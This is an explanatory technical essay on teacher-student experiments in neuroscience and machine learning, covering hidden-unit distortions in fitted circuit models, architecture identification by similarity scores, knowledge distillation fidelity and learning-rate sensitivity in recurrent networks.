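A single run can prove that training can find a solution, but it gives little information about how often it does. If one run in five produces a certain type of solution, there is a 41% chance that four runs all miss it and about a 1% chance that 20 runs do. More runs won't uncover solutions that the training method never finds. To find those, researchers have to change the starting weights, the architecture or the loss.

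Zucchet and colleagues analysed one student in their main attention experiment. Other students with the same loss probably compute nearly the same function, though they could arrange their units differently. In associative recall, the function could also differ between runs. Zucchet and colleagues describe one solution for each type of gate, so it is unclear how common the nine-unit solution is. Training 20 such networks and testing each on sequences with a repeated partner would give a first estimate.

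## Teachers that are only partly observed

Neuroscientists run a version of the teacher-student test in which the teacher is a brain. They record some of its neurons, train a recurrent network to reproduce the recordings, and study the network as a stand-in for the brain circuit.

The attention student could arrange its internal units in any way that gave the right outputs, but a student of a brain has to reproduce the activity of the recorded neurons, often with one unit for each neuron. Part of the teacher's state is therefore a training target, which ought to make the teacher's mechanism easier to recover. But even recordings of tens of thousands of neurons cover a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits, as *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) points out. Researchers also rarely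 know all the inputs that the recorded neurons receive.

The brain's true mechanism is unknown, so researchers test the practice on simulated teachers. *JEDI* (2026), for example, uses a chaotic recurrent network with known connections as a proxy for a neural system. Researchers can also hide some of a simulated teacher's units from the student and see what goes wrong.

### Two circuits that keep a running total

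Qian and colleagues simulated two circuits that add up an input signal over time. Both follow the equation

τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

where z is the activity of 500 units, u is the input, b sets how strongly each unit receives it, and J contains the connections between units. Without connections, a unit loses about 63% of its activity in time τ. If J multiplies a pattern of activity by λ, the pattern fades with time constant τ/(1 − λ). A pattern with λ = 0 therefore fades as fast as an isolated unit, and a pattern with λ = 1 never fades.

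One circuit is a line attractor, which has a continuous line of stable resting points in the space of possible activities. The input pushes the activity along the line, and the activity stays where the input leaves it, so its position records the total input. Activity pushed off the line returns to it. This requires one pattern with λ very close to 1 and much smaller values of λ for the other patterns. Qian and colleagues used 0.999 and 0.2, which give time constants of 1,000τ and 1.25τ.

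The other circuit is a feedforward chain. Each pattern of activity excites the next, and none excites itself, so every λ is 0. The circuit retains a signal only because the signal takes time to travel down the chain. A chain of D patterns can retain it for a time roughly proportional to Dτ. Each pattern is spread over many units, so the chain is hard to see in recordings of single units.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the units in each circuit, or 25 units, and fitted a linear student with a state of five numbers. The student received the true input, and its activity matched the recordings very well for both circuits. They then computed a score that Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, had defined for real recordings:

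score = log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the student's two longest time constants. By convention, a score above 1 indicates an approximate line attractor. Both students scored above 6, so the slowest pattern in each lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. The line attractor teacher scores about 9.6, and the chain teacher scores 0 because its time constants are all equal.

The student trained on the chain was too small to copy its teacher's method. A chain of five patterns holds a signal for only about 5τ, so a five-number student can have a long memory only if it has a λ close to 1.

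### How hidden units distort the fit

To find out when this happens, Qian and colleagues studied a simpler case in which independent random noise drives every unit and the student has one unit for each observed unit of the teacher. For a very long recording, the student's estimated connection matrix is

Â = P B S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ + ρI)⁻¹

B is the teacher's connection matrix, S is the covariance matrix of the activity of all its units, P selects the observed units, and ρ is a penalty on large weights. The formula describes a linear regression that uses the activity of the observed units to predict the input to each of them. If the recording includes every unit and ρ shrinks to zero, S cancels and the student recovers B exactly. If some units are hidden, the regression attributes their influence to observed units whose activity is correlated with theirs.

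Two units are enough to show the effect. Unit 1 drives unit 2 with weight w, both receive noise of equal strength, and neither has a connection to itself. Only unit 2 is observed. If the noise gives an isolated unit a variance of 1, then unit 1 has variance 1, the covariance between the units is w/2, and unit 2 has variance 1 + w²/2. The input to unit 2 is w times the activity of unit 1, so its covariance with unit 2 is w × w/2. Dividing by the variance of unit 2 gives the student's self-connection when ρ is zero:

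Â = (w²/2) / (1 + w²/2) = w²/(2 + w²)

For w = 4 this is 16/18, or 8/9. The student's time constant is therefore τ/(1 − 8/9) = 9τ, although both time constants in the teacher are τ. The student uses this longer memory in place of input from a hidden unit.

With the same noise, this student's activity has a variance of 9, exactly like unit 2's. It also predicts the average change over the next instant as well as any linear rule based on unit 2's current activity can. But it is wrong over longer delays. The correlation between unit 2's activity now and its activity 3τ later is 0.18 in the teacher but 0.72 in the student.

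A researcher who compared these correlations could therefore detect the error without perturbing the teacher. A linear student with one hidden unit could match the correlations at every delay, but only if both its time constants were τ. In this small example, the recording contains enough information to rule out the long memory, but a student with only one unit cannot use that information.

Longer chains make the error larger. If only the last unit of a 100-unit chain is observed and every connection has weight 1, the formula gives a time constant of about 11τ. Qian and colleagues also prove that if the number of observed units at the end of the chain stays fixed while the chain grows, the student reproduces the connections between those units but gives the earliest of them a self-connection that approaches 1. This self-connection replaces the whole hidden part of the chain. These results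 assume unlimited data, so recording the same units for longer would not remove the error.

Line attractors with symmetric connections, in which any two units influence each other equally, do not cause this problem. The student's time constants can't exceed the teacher's longest one, and if the teacher is close enough to a perfect line attractor, the student recovers its slow pattern even when most units are hidden. A fit with no slow pattern is therefore good evidence that the teacher is not a nearly perfect symmetric line attractor. Finding one slow pattern is only weak evidence for a line attractor, because a chain can produce it too.

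### Low-rank and nonlinear teachers

Many models of the cortex use connection matrices of low rank, which confine most of the activity to a few patterns. Qian and colleagues found that low rank did not ensure that a student recovered its teacher's dynamics, even though a small sample of neurons can reveal a few widely shared patterns. They built teachers of rank 2 and rank 3 whose λ values were all 0, and again observed 5% of the units. The students reproduced the recordings almost perfectly, but the rank-2 teacher's student had a false line attractor and the rank-3 teacher's student had a false plane of near-resting points.

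If λ goes above 1 in a linear student, the activity grows forever, which would contradict the recordings. In a nonlinear student whose units saturate, such as tanh units, the activity stays bounded, so λ can exceed 1 without that contradiction. Qian and colleagues tested this with a rank-2 teacher whose activity dies away without noise. When a tenth or less of the units were observed, students learned λ values with real parts above 1, which made their resting state unstable. Some then settled into an oscillation that continued without any input. In related experiments, students acquired stable resting points that the teacher lacked, or failed to learn some that it had.

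Qian and colleagues tried four fitting methods, including backpropagation through time, the usual way to train recurrent networks by gradient descent, and all four produced the wrong long-term behaviour. In another experiment they gave the student 200 extra units to represent unobserved neurons, and it still overestimated the λ values. Adding hidden units therefore does not reliably correct the error, though it might still help in other settings, since this student had only half as many units as its teacher and learned from a single recording of limited length.

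Researchers often choose the smallest student state that explains a set share of the variance in the recordings, which makes the error more likely. For the two integrator circuits, Qian and colleagues calculate that this rule would select a state of at most two numbers. A state that small cannot contain a long chain, so the rule favours line attractors before anyone looks at the fitted dynamics.

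### Cases in which the student recovered the dynamics

In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024), Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues obtained much better results with low-rank students. They trained a rank-2 teacher with noisy dynamics to oscillate, then added more noise to its recorded activity. A rank-2 student recovered the oscillation and the amount of noise in the teacher's dynamics. It also recovered the oscillation from simulated spikes, the brief pulses neurons use to communicate, although its state could be a scaled and shifted version of the teacher's.

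In another test, the teacher received a brief pulse that indicated one of eight angles and had to keep outputting the angle after the pulse ended. It learned an approximate ring attractor, in which resting points lie around a closed loop and the position on the loop stores the angle. The student received the same pulses and recovered the ring.

Pals and colleagues compared the rings by computing every resting point exactly. They used units whose response consists of straight segments, so the network is linear within each region of its state space. Twenty units with one bend each create 2²⁰ regions, or about a million, but the activity of a rank-2 network stays in a plane that crosses at most 211 of them. Checking these regions is quick and finds every resting point, whereas a numerical search can miss some.

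These successes don't contradict the failures under partial observation. Pals and colleagues gave the student the teacher's rank and noisy readings of the units' activity, so they mainly tested whether it could recover the teacher's dynamics despite noise. The false attractors appeared when most units were hidden and the teacher's memory depended on one activity pattern driving another.

Knowing the wiring can help too. In the simulated zebrafish study, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* used a search guided by a language model to write the code for two models, one constrained by the wiring and one unconstrained. Only the constrained model recovered the true mechanism. Its error in the strengths of influence between units was less than a thirtieth of the unconstrained model's. The unconstrained model predicted activity far better than standard forecasting methods on the kinds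 of visual motion in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on a new kind.

To test how the models recover from a sudden change, the study also set the units to their maximum activity and let each model relax, once as if the fish were swimming and once as if it were resting. The unconstrained model oscillated and decayed at the wrong rates, while the constrained model followed the true circuit closely.

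The wiring information revealed part of the answer, though not the signs or strengths of the connections, by ruling out the false feedback that the unconstrained model had used. The study recorded all 36 modelled units, so it does not show that a wiring diagram would correct for hidden ones. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical*, theoretical work has found that wiring alone often does not determine the dynamics, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can.

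Missing inputs can be as harmful as missing units. When the zebrafish study removed the visual input from the true circuit, the circuit's activity died away, and its forecasts became worse than simply predicting the average of recent activity. Ranking models by prediction error would therefore have placed the correct mechanism below this simple baseline.

### Recovering hidden states without their dynamics

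Even a student whose state reveals the hidden variables may not change that state in the right way. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, separated the two questions with a famous model of a nerve cell as the teacher. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the model in 1952 to explain how electrical pulses arise in the squid's giant nerve fibre. Besides the voltage V, it has three hidden variables called gates, n, m and h, which control the flow of sodium and potassium. Each gate x moves towards a target that depends on the voltage:

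dx/dt = (x_∞(V) − x) / τ_x(V)

The students received only current and voltage. They were given 15 milliseconds of a simulated recording and predicted the next 20 milliseconds. Their design included some physics, such as a state that relaxes at a speed set by the voltage, but not the gates or their equations.

After training, Zang and colleagues fitted a regression to recover the gates from the student's state and the voltage. They tested the regression for the fast gate m under voltage clamp, in which the experimenter sets the voltage and measures the current. They then used the same regression to translate the student's rates of change into a rate of change for m, and compared it with the rate given by the true equation at the same points. The scores below are R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

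| Size of the student's state | Value of m | Rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The imposed voltage alone gives a score of 0.976 for the value of m, so the scores for m are less impressive than they look. But the student's state does add information, because it removes at least two thirds of the remaining error.

The low scores for the rate of change have two sources. One is the error in m. If the regression overestimates a gate by e, the true equation gives a rate that is wrong by −e/τ_x, so the same error in the gate produces a larger error in the rate when the gate is faster. For an error of 0.01, the rate is wrong by 0.05 per millisecond if the time constant is 0.2 milliseconds, but by 0.002 per millisecond if it is 5 milliseconds. The other source is that the student's translated dynamics may not follow the true equation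 even at the recovered value of m. The two errors can cancel or add up, so students with nearly identical scores for the gate can have very different scores for its dynamics.

The fault could lie in the translation rather than the student. To check this, Zang and colleagues applied the same procedure to disguised versions of the true variables, and the scores for the rate of m were 0.995 and 0.970. More flexible regressions did not close the gap for the trained students. However, the rate scores for the largest state varied a lot between training runs, and the results cover only the designs they tested.

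The attention experiment avoided this gap because Zucchet and colleagues could also read from the λ values how the student's state changed from step to step. If a student's weights cannot be read this way, a successful regression does not test its dynamics.

### Perturbing the teacher and the student

Researchers can test a student's dynamics by changing the activity of the teacher and the student in the same way and comparing how they recover. In the two-unit example, the covariance between unit 2's activity now and its activity a time t later is

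9e^(−t/τ) + 8(t/τ)e^(−t/τ)

The left-hand term comes from unit 2's own memory, and the right-hand term from unit 1's input to it. A passive recording of unit 2 shows only their sum. If a researcher briefly excites unit 2 without affecting unit 1, the average extra activity in the teacher decays as e^(−t/τ) alone. After 3τ, 5% of it remains, compared with 72% in the student, which has a time constant of 9τ.

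The same idea can distinguish a line attractor from a chain. If a researcher excites the pattern that is slow in the student, a line attractor will hold the change, whereas in a chain the activity will move on to other patterns and eventually die out. But exciting the start of a long chain can also produce lasting activity, so the stimulation has to target the right pattern. Qian and colleagues leave open how precise it would need to be. When the student's state is a few abstract numbers, it can also be unclear what change to that state corresponds to stimulating a particular neuron.

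Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, added perturbations to the training data. They simulated three proposed decision-making mechanisms, in which activity decays towards a single resting point, accumulates evidence along a line attractor, or falls into one of two stable states. Passive recordings of these circuits can look the same. During training, random interventions repeatedly overrode parts of the hidden state, which broke their dependence on the past. Nonlinear students trained on these data recovered all three mechanisms. Linear students recovered the single resting point and the line attractor but merged the two stable states into one, because a linear system cannot have two separate stable states.

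For the circuit with two stable states, Tolle and colleagues also varied the number of interventions. The student's recovery of the hidden state was near chance without interventions and almost perfect with about 600. Varying the strength of the interventions helped more than varying their timing. The student could reconstruct the recordings almost perfectly even when it had the wrong hidden state. Its accuracy in predicting a whole recording from the starting state alone was a much better guide to whether it had recovered the right one.

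Tolle and colleagues prove that suitable interventions determine the hidden variables up to their order, scale and zero point. For any two variables, some intervention must affect one but not the other. The proof also assumes that, apart from noise, different hidden states always produce different observations. The two-unit example breaks this assumption because unit 1 can take any value without changing unit 2's current reading. The theorem therefore does not cover circuits in which unrecorded neurons carry information absent from the recorded activity at that moment.

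When the teacher is a real brain, researchers can check the student's predictions for new perturbations, but they can't compare its hidden state with the true one. Tolle and colleagues tested such predictions using recordings from one epilepsy patient. For stimulation at a site absent from the training data, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.71 for the nonlinear student and 0.37 for the linear one. The new site was only 3.5 millimetres from the nearest training site, so this is a modest test of generalisation.

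Neuroscientists have also begun to perturb circuits that fitted models had identified as line attractors. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) describes such experiments in the mouse hypothalamus, where Nair and colleagues had found an approximate line attractor from recordings. These experiments test how the circuit itself responds when its activity changes, which a high line attractor score cannot show.

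## Students built differently from their teachers

When the teacher is a brain, even its architecture is uncertain. Neuroscientists often compare several artificial networks with the same recordings of brain activity and take the best-fitting network as a clue to how the brain is built. In 2019, for example, Kar and colleagues argued that recurrent connections matter in the visual system, partly because recurrent networks better predicted the activity of its neurons.

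In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this kind of inference by replacing the brain with networks of known architecture. If the best fit reveals the architecture, then another network of the same architecture should fit each one best.

### Whether the best fit reveals the architecture

The six candidates were all image-recognition networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The others were the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision Transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which applies fully connected layers to patches of the image. Han and colleagues chose one design as the target, recorded 3,000 units in each of its layers as it processed 3,200 images, and compared the recordings with all six candidates. The candidate with the target's design usually had different weights because its training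 started from different random values.

They used two scores. For the first, a linear regression predicts each target unit from one layer of the candidate, and the score is the median correlation between predicted and true activity. The second, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares whole layers:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are matrices of the two layers' activity, with a row for each image, a column for each unit, and each unit's average subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one layer is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

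Regression and CKA respond differently to changes that need not affect what a network computes. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, and another has the same units with one scaled up tenfold. Regression predicts either layer perfectly from the other, but their CKA is only 0.71. Later weights in a gated linear student can cancel such a rescaling, so a low CKA does not prove that the student computes something different. A perfect regression score, however, may not single out the right attention teacher, as with the probes of that student's memory units.

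With regression, the correct design scored highest for most target layers, but a different design scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. The most serious mistake was that the recurrent CORnet-S sometimes matched ResNet18 best, although ResNet18 has no recurrent connections. A researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly inferred recurrence. With CKA, the correct design always scored highest, though some wrong designs scored almost as high.

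This test was easier than a real experiment. The simulated recordings contained no noise, the correct design was always among the candidates, and each layer supplied 3,000 units, far more than the few hundred neurons a typical study records across several brain areas. When Han and colleagues used every unit in the target, CKA separated the designs more clearly. Images of objects and natural scenes also worked better than textures and noise, but the texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000, which may explain some of the difference.

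Researchers usually want to know which family of designs the brain resembles, since they rarely expect a candidate to match it in every detail. Han and colleagues therefore left the target's exact design out of the candidates and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision Transformers. When the target was the convolutional ResNet34, CKA showed no significant difference between the families in seven layers, and regression showed none in six. Scores also varied so much within each family that which family scored higher could depend on the networks a researcher chose to test.

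A high score also doesn't prove that the student and teacher share a design. AlexNet predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. Han and colleagues suggest using inputs on which rival designs should respond differently, instead of measuring overall fit. For example, a network with only local connections should show no interaction between distant parts of an image, while a densely connected one could.

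*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) applies the same kind of test to behaviour. One model generates simulated odd-one-out judgements, and every candidate, including that model, is then fitted to them from scratch. The test succeeds only if the model that generated the judgements predicts them best. According to the paper's subtitle, the best-fitting model may not be the right one.

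### Scores for sequence models

The type of language model that appears to match brain activity best has changed over time. In *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019), models built from LSTMs matched best, although all the correlations were low. The survey *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023) describes a 2021 comparison of 43 models in which Transformers did better than recurrent networks. Larger models also did better in that comparison, so the ranking may partly reflect size.

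More recent work gives less reason to favour either family. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found a similar match to the brain in state space models. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared models with brain activity from people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The match was stable across languages and model layers. The study concluded that this match reveals less about shared computation than researchers had assumed.

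These studies cannot check whether their scores can be used to identify the right architecture, because nobody knows which architecture the brain has. A direct test would use a recurrent network and a Transformer as targets in turn, and check whether each score correctly identifies the target's architecture. The results for vision networks give little reason to assume that it would.

### Passing on recurrent tendencies

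A student with a different architecture from its teacher might still learn to compute partly as the teacher does. Engineers use knowledge distillation, which trains a student on another network's output probabilities, mainly to make large models smaller. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, used it to test whether Transformers could acquire the tendencies of LSTMs.

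Abnar and colleagues' main task was to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. LSTMs did better than Transformers. Abnar and colleagues attributed this advantage to three features of recurrent networks: they read input in order, compress past input into a limited state, and apply the same function at every step.

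They also built Transformers with some of these features. The table shows each type's accuracy when trained on the correct answers and when trained only on a teacher's outputs. The LSTM's own accuracy was 97.7%.

| Student | Correct answers | Transformer teacher | LSTM teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Transformer that reads in order | 96.4% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
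| The same, with one layer's weights reused at every depth | 96.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% |

The Transformer teacher gave little or no benefit, so learning from probabilities instead of right answers does not by itself explain the improvement. Students closer in design to the LSTM teacher gained more of its advantage. It closed about a quarter of the gap for the standard Transformer, over 60% for the version that reads in order, and over 70% for the one that also reuses its weights.

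Abnar and colleagues also compared activity in the networks' last hidden layer. When the task was to predict the next word, Transformers taught by LSTMs resembled LSTMs more than independently trained Transformers did. This is weak evidence about mechanism because the last hidden layer is one step from the output. Training two networks to give the same outputs tends to make their last layers similar, whatever happens in earlier layers.

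A second experiment tested a convolutional teacher and a fully connected student on unfamiliar inputs. Both saw only ordinary handwritten digits in training. On digits shifted to a new position, the teacher was 98.1% accurate. The fully connected network was 37.3% accurate when trained without a teacher, 39.5% with a fully connected teacher, and 51.0% with the convolutional teacher. Some of the convolutional teacher's tolerance for shifts therefore passed to the student through outputs on unshifted digits, but more than three quarters of the accuracy gap between the two networks remained, which a student that had taken over the teacher's mechanism would have closed.

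### Students that do not match even when they can

Students can also fail to match their teachers when both have the same architecture. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave students the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect match was always possible. A small network that classified handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images when it had enough training data. Larger networks that sorted photographs into 100 categories agreed with their teachers much less often.

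Agreement on test images can be misleading because accurate networks agree whenever both are right. If a teacher is 95% accurate and another network is 75% accurate, they must agree on at least 70% of images, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

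Fidelity might have been low because the training data were not enough to determine the teacher's function, or because training failed to find weights that fitted even those data. Stanton and colleagues distinguished these explanations by measuring agreement on the training images. In one experiment, it was only 79.0% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. The longer run also omitted weight decay, so the extra time may not account for the whole improvement. Either way, the student failed to match its teacher even on the images it was trained on, much as the LSTM could represent the attention teacher but did not learn to.

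They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, training still ended in a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. A good solution therefore existed, but gradient descent from ordinary starting weights did not reach it.

In the same networks, a high CKA score did not guarantee that a student would agree with its teacher. Students that started from random weights had average CKA scores between 0.89 and 0.94 with their teachers across three groups of layers, but disagreed with them on 23% of test images.

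Adding artificial images to the training data made students agree more with the teacher on new images but less on the training images, because there was more to fit. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this trade-off in their main experiment, where a small student with a well-suited design reached almost zero loss on a constant supply of new sequences.

### Accuracy without fidelity in language models

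A student can also do well without matching its teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen model's average mathematics score by 10.4 points but the largest student's by only 0.2.

They then asked whether the students that agreed most with their teachers were also the most accurate. On six mathematics tests, the rank correlation between accuracy and agreement ranged from −0.09 to −0.63, and two of the correlations were statistically significant. On eight tests of common sense, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant.

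Student size may explain some of the negative correlations, because agreement after distillation fell as students grew, and larger models usually solve more problems. Comparing students of the same size would be a cleaner test.

Ramesh and colleagues also compared the reasoning that students and teachers wrote out, using a score based on shared sequences of words. The score's correlation with accuracy on mathematics was between −0.25 and 0.01. The score doesn't directly measure internal mechanism, and two models can describe the same method in different words. But a second measure, based on similarity of meaning, gave nearly the same ranking.

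The students still learned a great deal from their teachers' outputs, although they did not become close copies of their teachers. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy noise to the outputs of a 3-billion-parameter teacher, the smallest student's average mathematics score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

### Circuits before and after distillation

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) examines what changes inside a student by comparing GPT-2, a 12-layer Transformer, with its six-layer student DistilGPT2. Both models had to continue sequences such as 1, 2, 3 that were hidden among irrelevant words. Haskins and Adams looked for the attention heads (attention units that work in parallel within a layer) and feedforward layers that each model needed for the task.

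They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for the correct number to its probability for the last number in the input. It was 6.12 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student. The table shows how far it fell when they disabled the head that did each job.

| Job of the head | Fall in teacher | Fall in student |
|---|---|---|
| Detect repeated items | 28% | No such head found |
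| Detect numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Carry numbers to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Find the number to increase | 35% | 78% |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student depends more heavily on fewer parts and is therefore more fragile. The percentages exaggerate the contrast because the student starts from a lower score. Disabling the head that carries numbers lowers the teacher's score by about 2.5 points and the student's by about 2.7. Disabling the head that detects numbers still affects the student much more, lowering its score by about 3.3 points, compared with about 2.0 for the teacher.

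Other parts of the computation were also organised differently in the student. One of its feedforward layers resembled two consecutive layers in the teacher, and Haskins and Adams think it performs the functions of both. Another teacher layer, which had biased the answer towards the last number in the text, had no clear counterpart in the student.

It is tempting to conclude that the student rediscovered the teacher's number-handling heads from its outputs. But according to Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, DistilGPT2 began training with copies of every other teacher layer. The positions of the matching heads suggest that the student inherited them:

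- Head 4 in the teacher's layer 4 matches head 4 in the student's layer 2.
- Head 11 in layer 7 matches head 11 in layer 3.
- Head 1 in layer 9 matches head 1 in layer 4.

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Each layer has 12 heads, so if the student had developed all three independently, the chance that they would have the same numbers as in the teacher would be 1 in 1,728.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested both models on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. The student was 87.3% accurate, compared with 94.0% for the teacher. Head 1 in the student's layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 in the teacher's layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student moving the mechanism into an earlier layer. A simpler explanation is that the head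 was copied from the teacher and training only had to preserve it.

The student failed on the other task. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a bottle to someone, a model should predict "Mary". GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. The attention patterns of some student heads correlated with those of the teacher's key heads at up to 0.78, but none of those student heads favoured the correct name.

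Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that this circuit needs more layers than the student has. Depth may not be the whole reason, because if the student's layer 4 started as a copy of the teacher's layer 9, the student began with two of the heads that select the name in GPT-2, but training did not keep them working.

Haskins and Adams proposed an alignment score that summarises such comparisons. It pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component, then multiplies their similarity by how closely their importance to the task matches. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.92 on the task with two names. But their reported logit differences imply a mean of about −0.5 for the student, so on average it gave the wrong name a higher logit in these tests too.

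They take such cases as evidence that performance is a poor guide to internal similarity. But the same cases could mean that the similarity score is a poor guide to whether the student has the teacher's mechanism. Two similar components that are unimportant in both models add as much to the score as two important ones, so a student can score highly without the few parts that produce the answer. GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.77 on the number task, although DistilBERT was not GPT-2's student.

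### Training the student's internals

Some researchers train the student to imitate parts of the teacher's mechanism as well as its answers. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) trained small Llama models to match individual attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Their loss included a term that fell as the CKA between paired student and teacher heads rose. One task was to remember which object was in which box.

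They paired heads by disabling each one and measuring the effect on accuracy. The student's baseline accuracy cancels out of their formula, so a student head is paired with the teacher head whose removal leaves the most similar accuracy. This does not ensure that the two heads perform the same function. Before training, the paired heads in the 1-billion-parameter student had an average CKA of 0.37, barely above the 0.30 to 0.35 for other pairings.

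| Measure in the 1-billion-parameter student | Before training | Answers only | Answers and heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation between paired heads' causal effects | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The increase in CKA shows only that training met its objective. The other two rows are better evidence because the loss did not include those measures. Wadhwa and colleagues measured causal effects by transferring activity between runs and recording how the answer changed. Paired heads had become more alike in their influence on the answer, so the student had taken on part of the teacher's mechanism. Head matching also raised a 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 72% to 82%, compared with 78% for ordinary distillation and 85% for the teacher. Matching randomly paired heads reduced accuracy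 to 63%.

A student with a different architecture can learn from its teacher's internals in the same way. In *Attention Bridge*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba students to imitate Transformers. At each step, Mamba computes a vector B_t that controls how the input enters the state and a vector C_t that controls how the output reads from it. If the old state does not fade, Mamba's computation is linear self-attention with the input as the value, B_t as the key and C_t as the query. The researchers added a loss that penalises the squared distance between the teacher's keys and a transformed B_t, and between the teacher's queries and a transformed C_t. Two small networks perform these transformations and are discarded after training.

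After this training, attention patterns in the middle and later layers of a Mamba student looked much more like a Transformer's. However, the training loss contained the teacher's keys and queries, and Wang and colleagues had set the starting weights so that the state hardly decayed. The resemblance therefore shows that Mamba can represent these quantities and that gradient descent can train it to do so, but it is not evidence that Mamba learns attention on its own. Zucchet and colleagues never gave their gated linear student its teacher's keys, values or queries, so finding them in its units is evidence that training on outputs can produce them.

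Because the transformations are nonlinear networks, a low loss means only that the teacher's keys can be computed from B_t, which may itself be quite different from them. The teacher also applies a softmax to its scores and Mamba does not, so even identical keys and queries would give different outputs.

Trained on a tenth of the ImageNet photographs, a student reached 32.9% accuracy without a teacher, 42.0% when it learned from the teacher's outputs and 49.2% when it also learned from the keys and queries. Learning from outputs, keys and queries gave only 43.1% when the student began with Mamba's usual starting weights, which make the state fade, so the match between the two recurrences was important. But pairing student and teacher layers at random worked almost as well as pairing them by depth, so the benefit did not depend on each student layer learning the function of a particular teacher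 layer.

Too much matching made students worse. On the full ImageNet dataset, a student that matched keys and queries throughout training reached 71.3% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for one that learned only from outputs. A student that stopped matching after 50 of the 300 passes reached 74.9%. In a language experiment, Wang and colleagues added a stage in which the student also matched the teacher's hidden activity. The student's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose from 54.4 to 63.1. They suggest that prolonged matching keeps a student from developing representations that suit its own architecture.

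## Learning rates and their schedules

Several of the students described so far failed to match teachers that they could represent. A badly chosen learning rate can cause this by itself, and we cannot tell from the final loss whether the rate or the architecture is responsible.

Suppose the loss is ½a(w − w*)², where w is a single weight, w* is its best value and a is the curvature, or how sharply the loss rises away from w*. Each step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the distance from w* by 1 − ηa. With a = 100 and η = 0.019, the factor is −0.9, so the weight jumps back and forth across w* but gets closer each time. With η = 0.021, the factor is −1.1, and after 100 steps the distance has grown almost 14,000-fold.

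At η = 0.019, a second weight with a = 0.01 still has 83% of its original error after 1,000 steps. A slightly higher rate makes the first weight diverge, and a lower one slows the second even more. In both cases the researcher sees a network that has not learned its task.

Failed runs at a single learning rate, however many there are, do not show that an architecture can't do a task.

### Why long memories are sensitive

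A recurrent network applies the same λ at every step, so a small change in λ alters every update, and the effects accumulate. Take a unit with λ = 1 that adds up random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Changing λ by a small amount ε changes the state after t steps by an amount whose average square is

ε² (1² + 2² + … + (t − 1)²)

The sum in brackets is 10,416 for 32 steps and about 44.6 million for 512. If the loss is half the squared error in the final state, this sum is the curvature a. Making the sequences 16 times as long therefore lowers the highest safe learning rate for λ by a factor of more than 4,000.

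Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, call this the curse of memory. They point out that it arises even when every λ is below 1 and the state cannot explode, so keeping a network stable does not make it easy to train.

The gated linear student uses the formula λ = exp(−exp(ν)), which reduces the problem because a given change in ν moves λ less as λ approaches 1. On very long sequences, raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the curvature about 950-fold if training adjusts λ directly, but only about tenfold if it adjusts ν.

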